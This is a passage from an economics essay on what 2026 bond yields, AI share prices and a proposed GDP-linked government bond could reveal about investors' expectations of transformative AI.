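They use share prices for the period after 2030. In May 2026 the S&P 500 cost about 94 times its yearly dividends, a yield of roughly 1 per cent. If investors want a real return of 8 per cent, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 per cent a year, which in the model requires a 4 per cent yearly chance of another jump. The 4 per cent figure is probably too high, because American companies also return a lot of money to investors by buying back shares, and counting buybacks would reduce the growth that investors need to expect.

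The model's most useful result may be that the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point even with expected long-term growth of about 7 per cent a year, because uncertainty pushes the rate down while growth pushes it up. The extra return on shares rises by about three percentage points. Companies could therefore be right to spend a trillion dollars a year on AI even if bond yields hardly react.

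### Yields and AI shares in 2026

Bond yields rose in 2026, and in August a worldwide sell-off pushed them to their highest level in two decades, according to Fortune (2026). At first sight, this is what someone expecting transformative AI would have predicted.

Investors mostly gave other reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that the American government owed $40 trillion and was on course to borrow another $2 trillion that year. In another Fortune article (2026), the strategist David Kelly attributed only 0.07 percentage points of one rise in yields to inflation fears and most of the rest to the amount of debt the government would have to sell. *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (Axios, 2026) adds that AI companies were competing with the government for lenders. Yields also rose in most other G7 countries. That fits worries about debt, which many of those countries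 share, but it also fits transformative AI, which would affect them all.

AI companies' borrowing can raise yields even if investors haven't changed their view of when transformative AI will arrive. Policy can also hide the signal, because if yields rise on expectations of an AI boom, officials may push them back down. The Treasury enlarged a programme to buy back its own bonds after the 30-year yield jumped, and central banks sometimes buy bonds when they think the market is malfunctioning.

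AI shares fell in the autumn. Investors are unlikely to have sold because they thought AI had stalled, since in November METR reported that AI was improving faster than before and the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier. Shares can also fall because investors doubt that AI companies can keep raising money or that their spending will pay off.

Such doubts are mainly about who will pay for AI and who will profit from it, but they could also affect when it arrives. If companies find it harder to raise money, compute grows more slowly and forecasts based on compute thresholds move later.

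Another possible explanation, from Pástor and Veronesi's model, is that AI shares fell because the whole economy is coming to depend on AI. If so, the model predicts that other companies' shares will become more volatile and that AI shares will react more strongly to the rest of the market. A few months of data are too little to test this, because their internet study used about two years of daily returns to calculate beta, the measure of that reaction. In Caballero's model, share prices can turn out to have been too high while the data centres remain and make the economy permanently more productive.

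Competition makes AI share prices even harder to interpret. In *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022) used over a million patents to study how investors value inventions during bubbles. During a bubble, an invention raised its owner's share price by 40 per cent more than later results justified, while rivals' shares barely moved even though their profits suffered. They propose that this happens because investors disagree about which companies will succeed. Suppose five AI companies compete for a market worth $5 trillion, and each one's shareholders give it a 40 per cent chance of winning the whole market. Together the companies would be priced at $10 trillion, twice the market's worth. Adding up their market values would then greatly exaggerate how much investors as a whole expect from AI.

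### Which prices would be informative

Since any single price can move for several reasons, a forecaster needs prices that react differently to each kind of news.

| News | Long-term real yields | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI is closer and most people will gain | Rise, mainly for the years after it is due | Similar rise in countries with little debt |
| Transformative AI is closer and few people will gain | Stay flat or fall | Shares offer a much higher expected return |
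| AI companies need to borrow more | Rise | AI companies pay more to borrow than other companies |
| Governments look less able to pay | Rise | Default insurance costs more, mostly in indebted countries |
| One AI company is beating another | Hardly change | The winner's shares rise and its rivals' eventually fall |

The clearest sign that investors expect widely shared growth would be a rise in real interest rates for a distant period, say 2036 to 2046, in several countries with sound public finances. The rise should follow news about what AI can do rather than news about government borrowing or elections, and AI companies' borrowing costs should not rise relative to other companies'. Even together, these signs couldn't show whether investors expected a boom or human extinction, and they would miss a boom that left most people out.

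A government could help with the second problem by selling a new kind of bond, whose payment grows in line with GDP, alongside ordinary inflation-linked bonds. The table uses the earlier example of a 30-year bond, in which growth is 2 per cent but may jump to 30 per cent after year 15. Both bonds pay one dollar at today's level of GDP. In the last row, the economy booms but the bondholders' own consumption stops growing in year 15.

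| What investors expect | Price of the inflation-linked bond | Price of the GDP-linked bond |
|---|---|---|
| No boom | 41 cents | 74 cents |
| A boom that everyone shares | 0.6 cents | 74 cents |
| A boom that bondholders miss | 55 cents | $67 |

If everyone shares in the boom, the GDP-linked bond pays far more, but each dollar is worth correspondingly less to people who are already rich. If bondholders don't share in it, the payment would be very valuable to them. But the real price would be far below $67, because anyone able to buy such a bond could also buy shares and benefit from the boom that way. The two bonds would still move differently in each case, a difference that the prices of ordinary Treasuries alone can't show.
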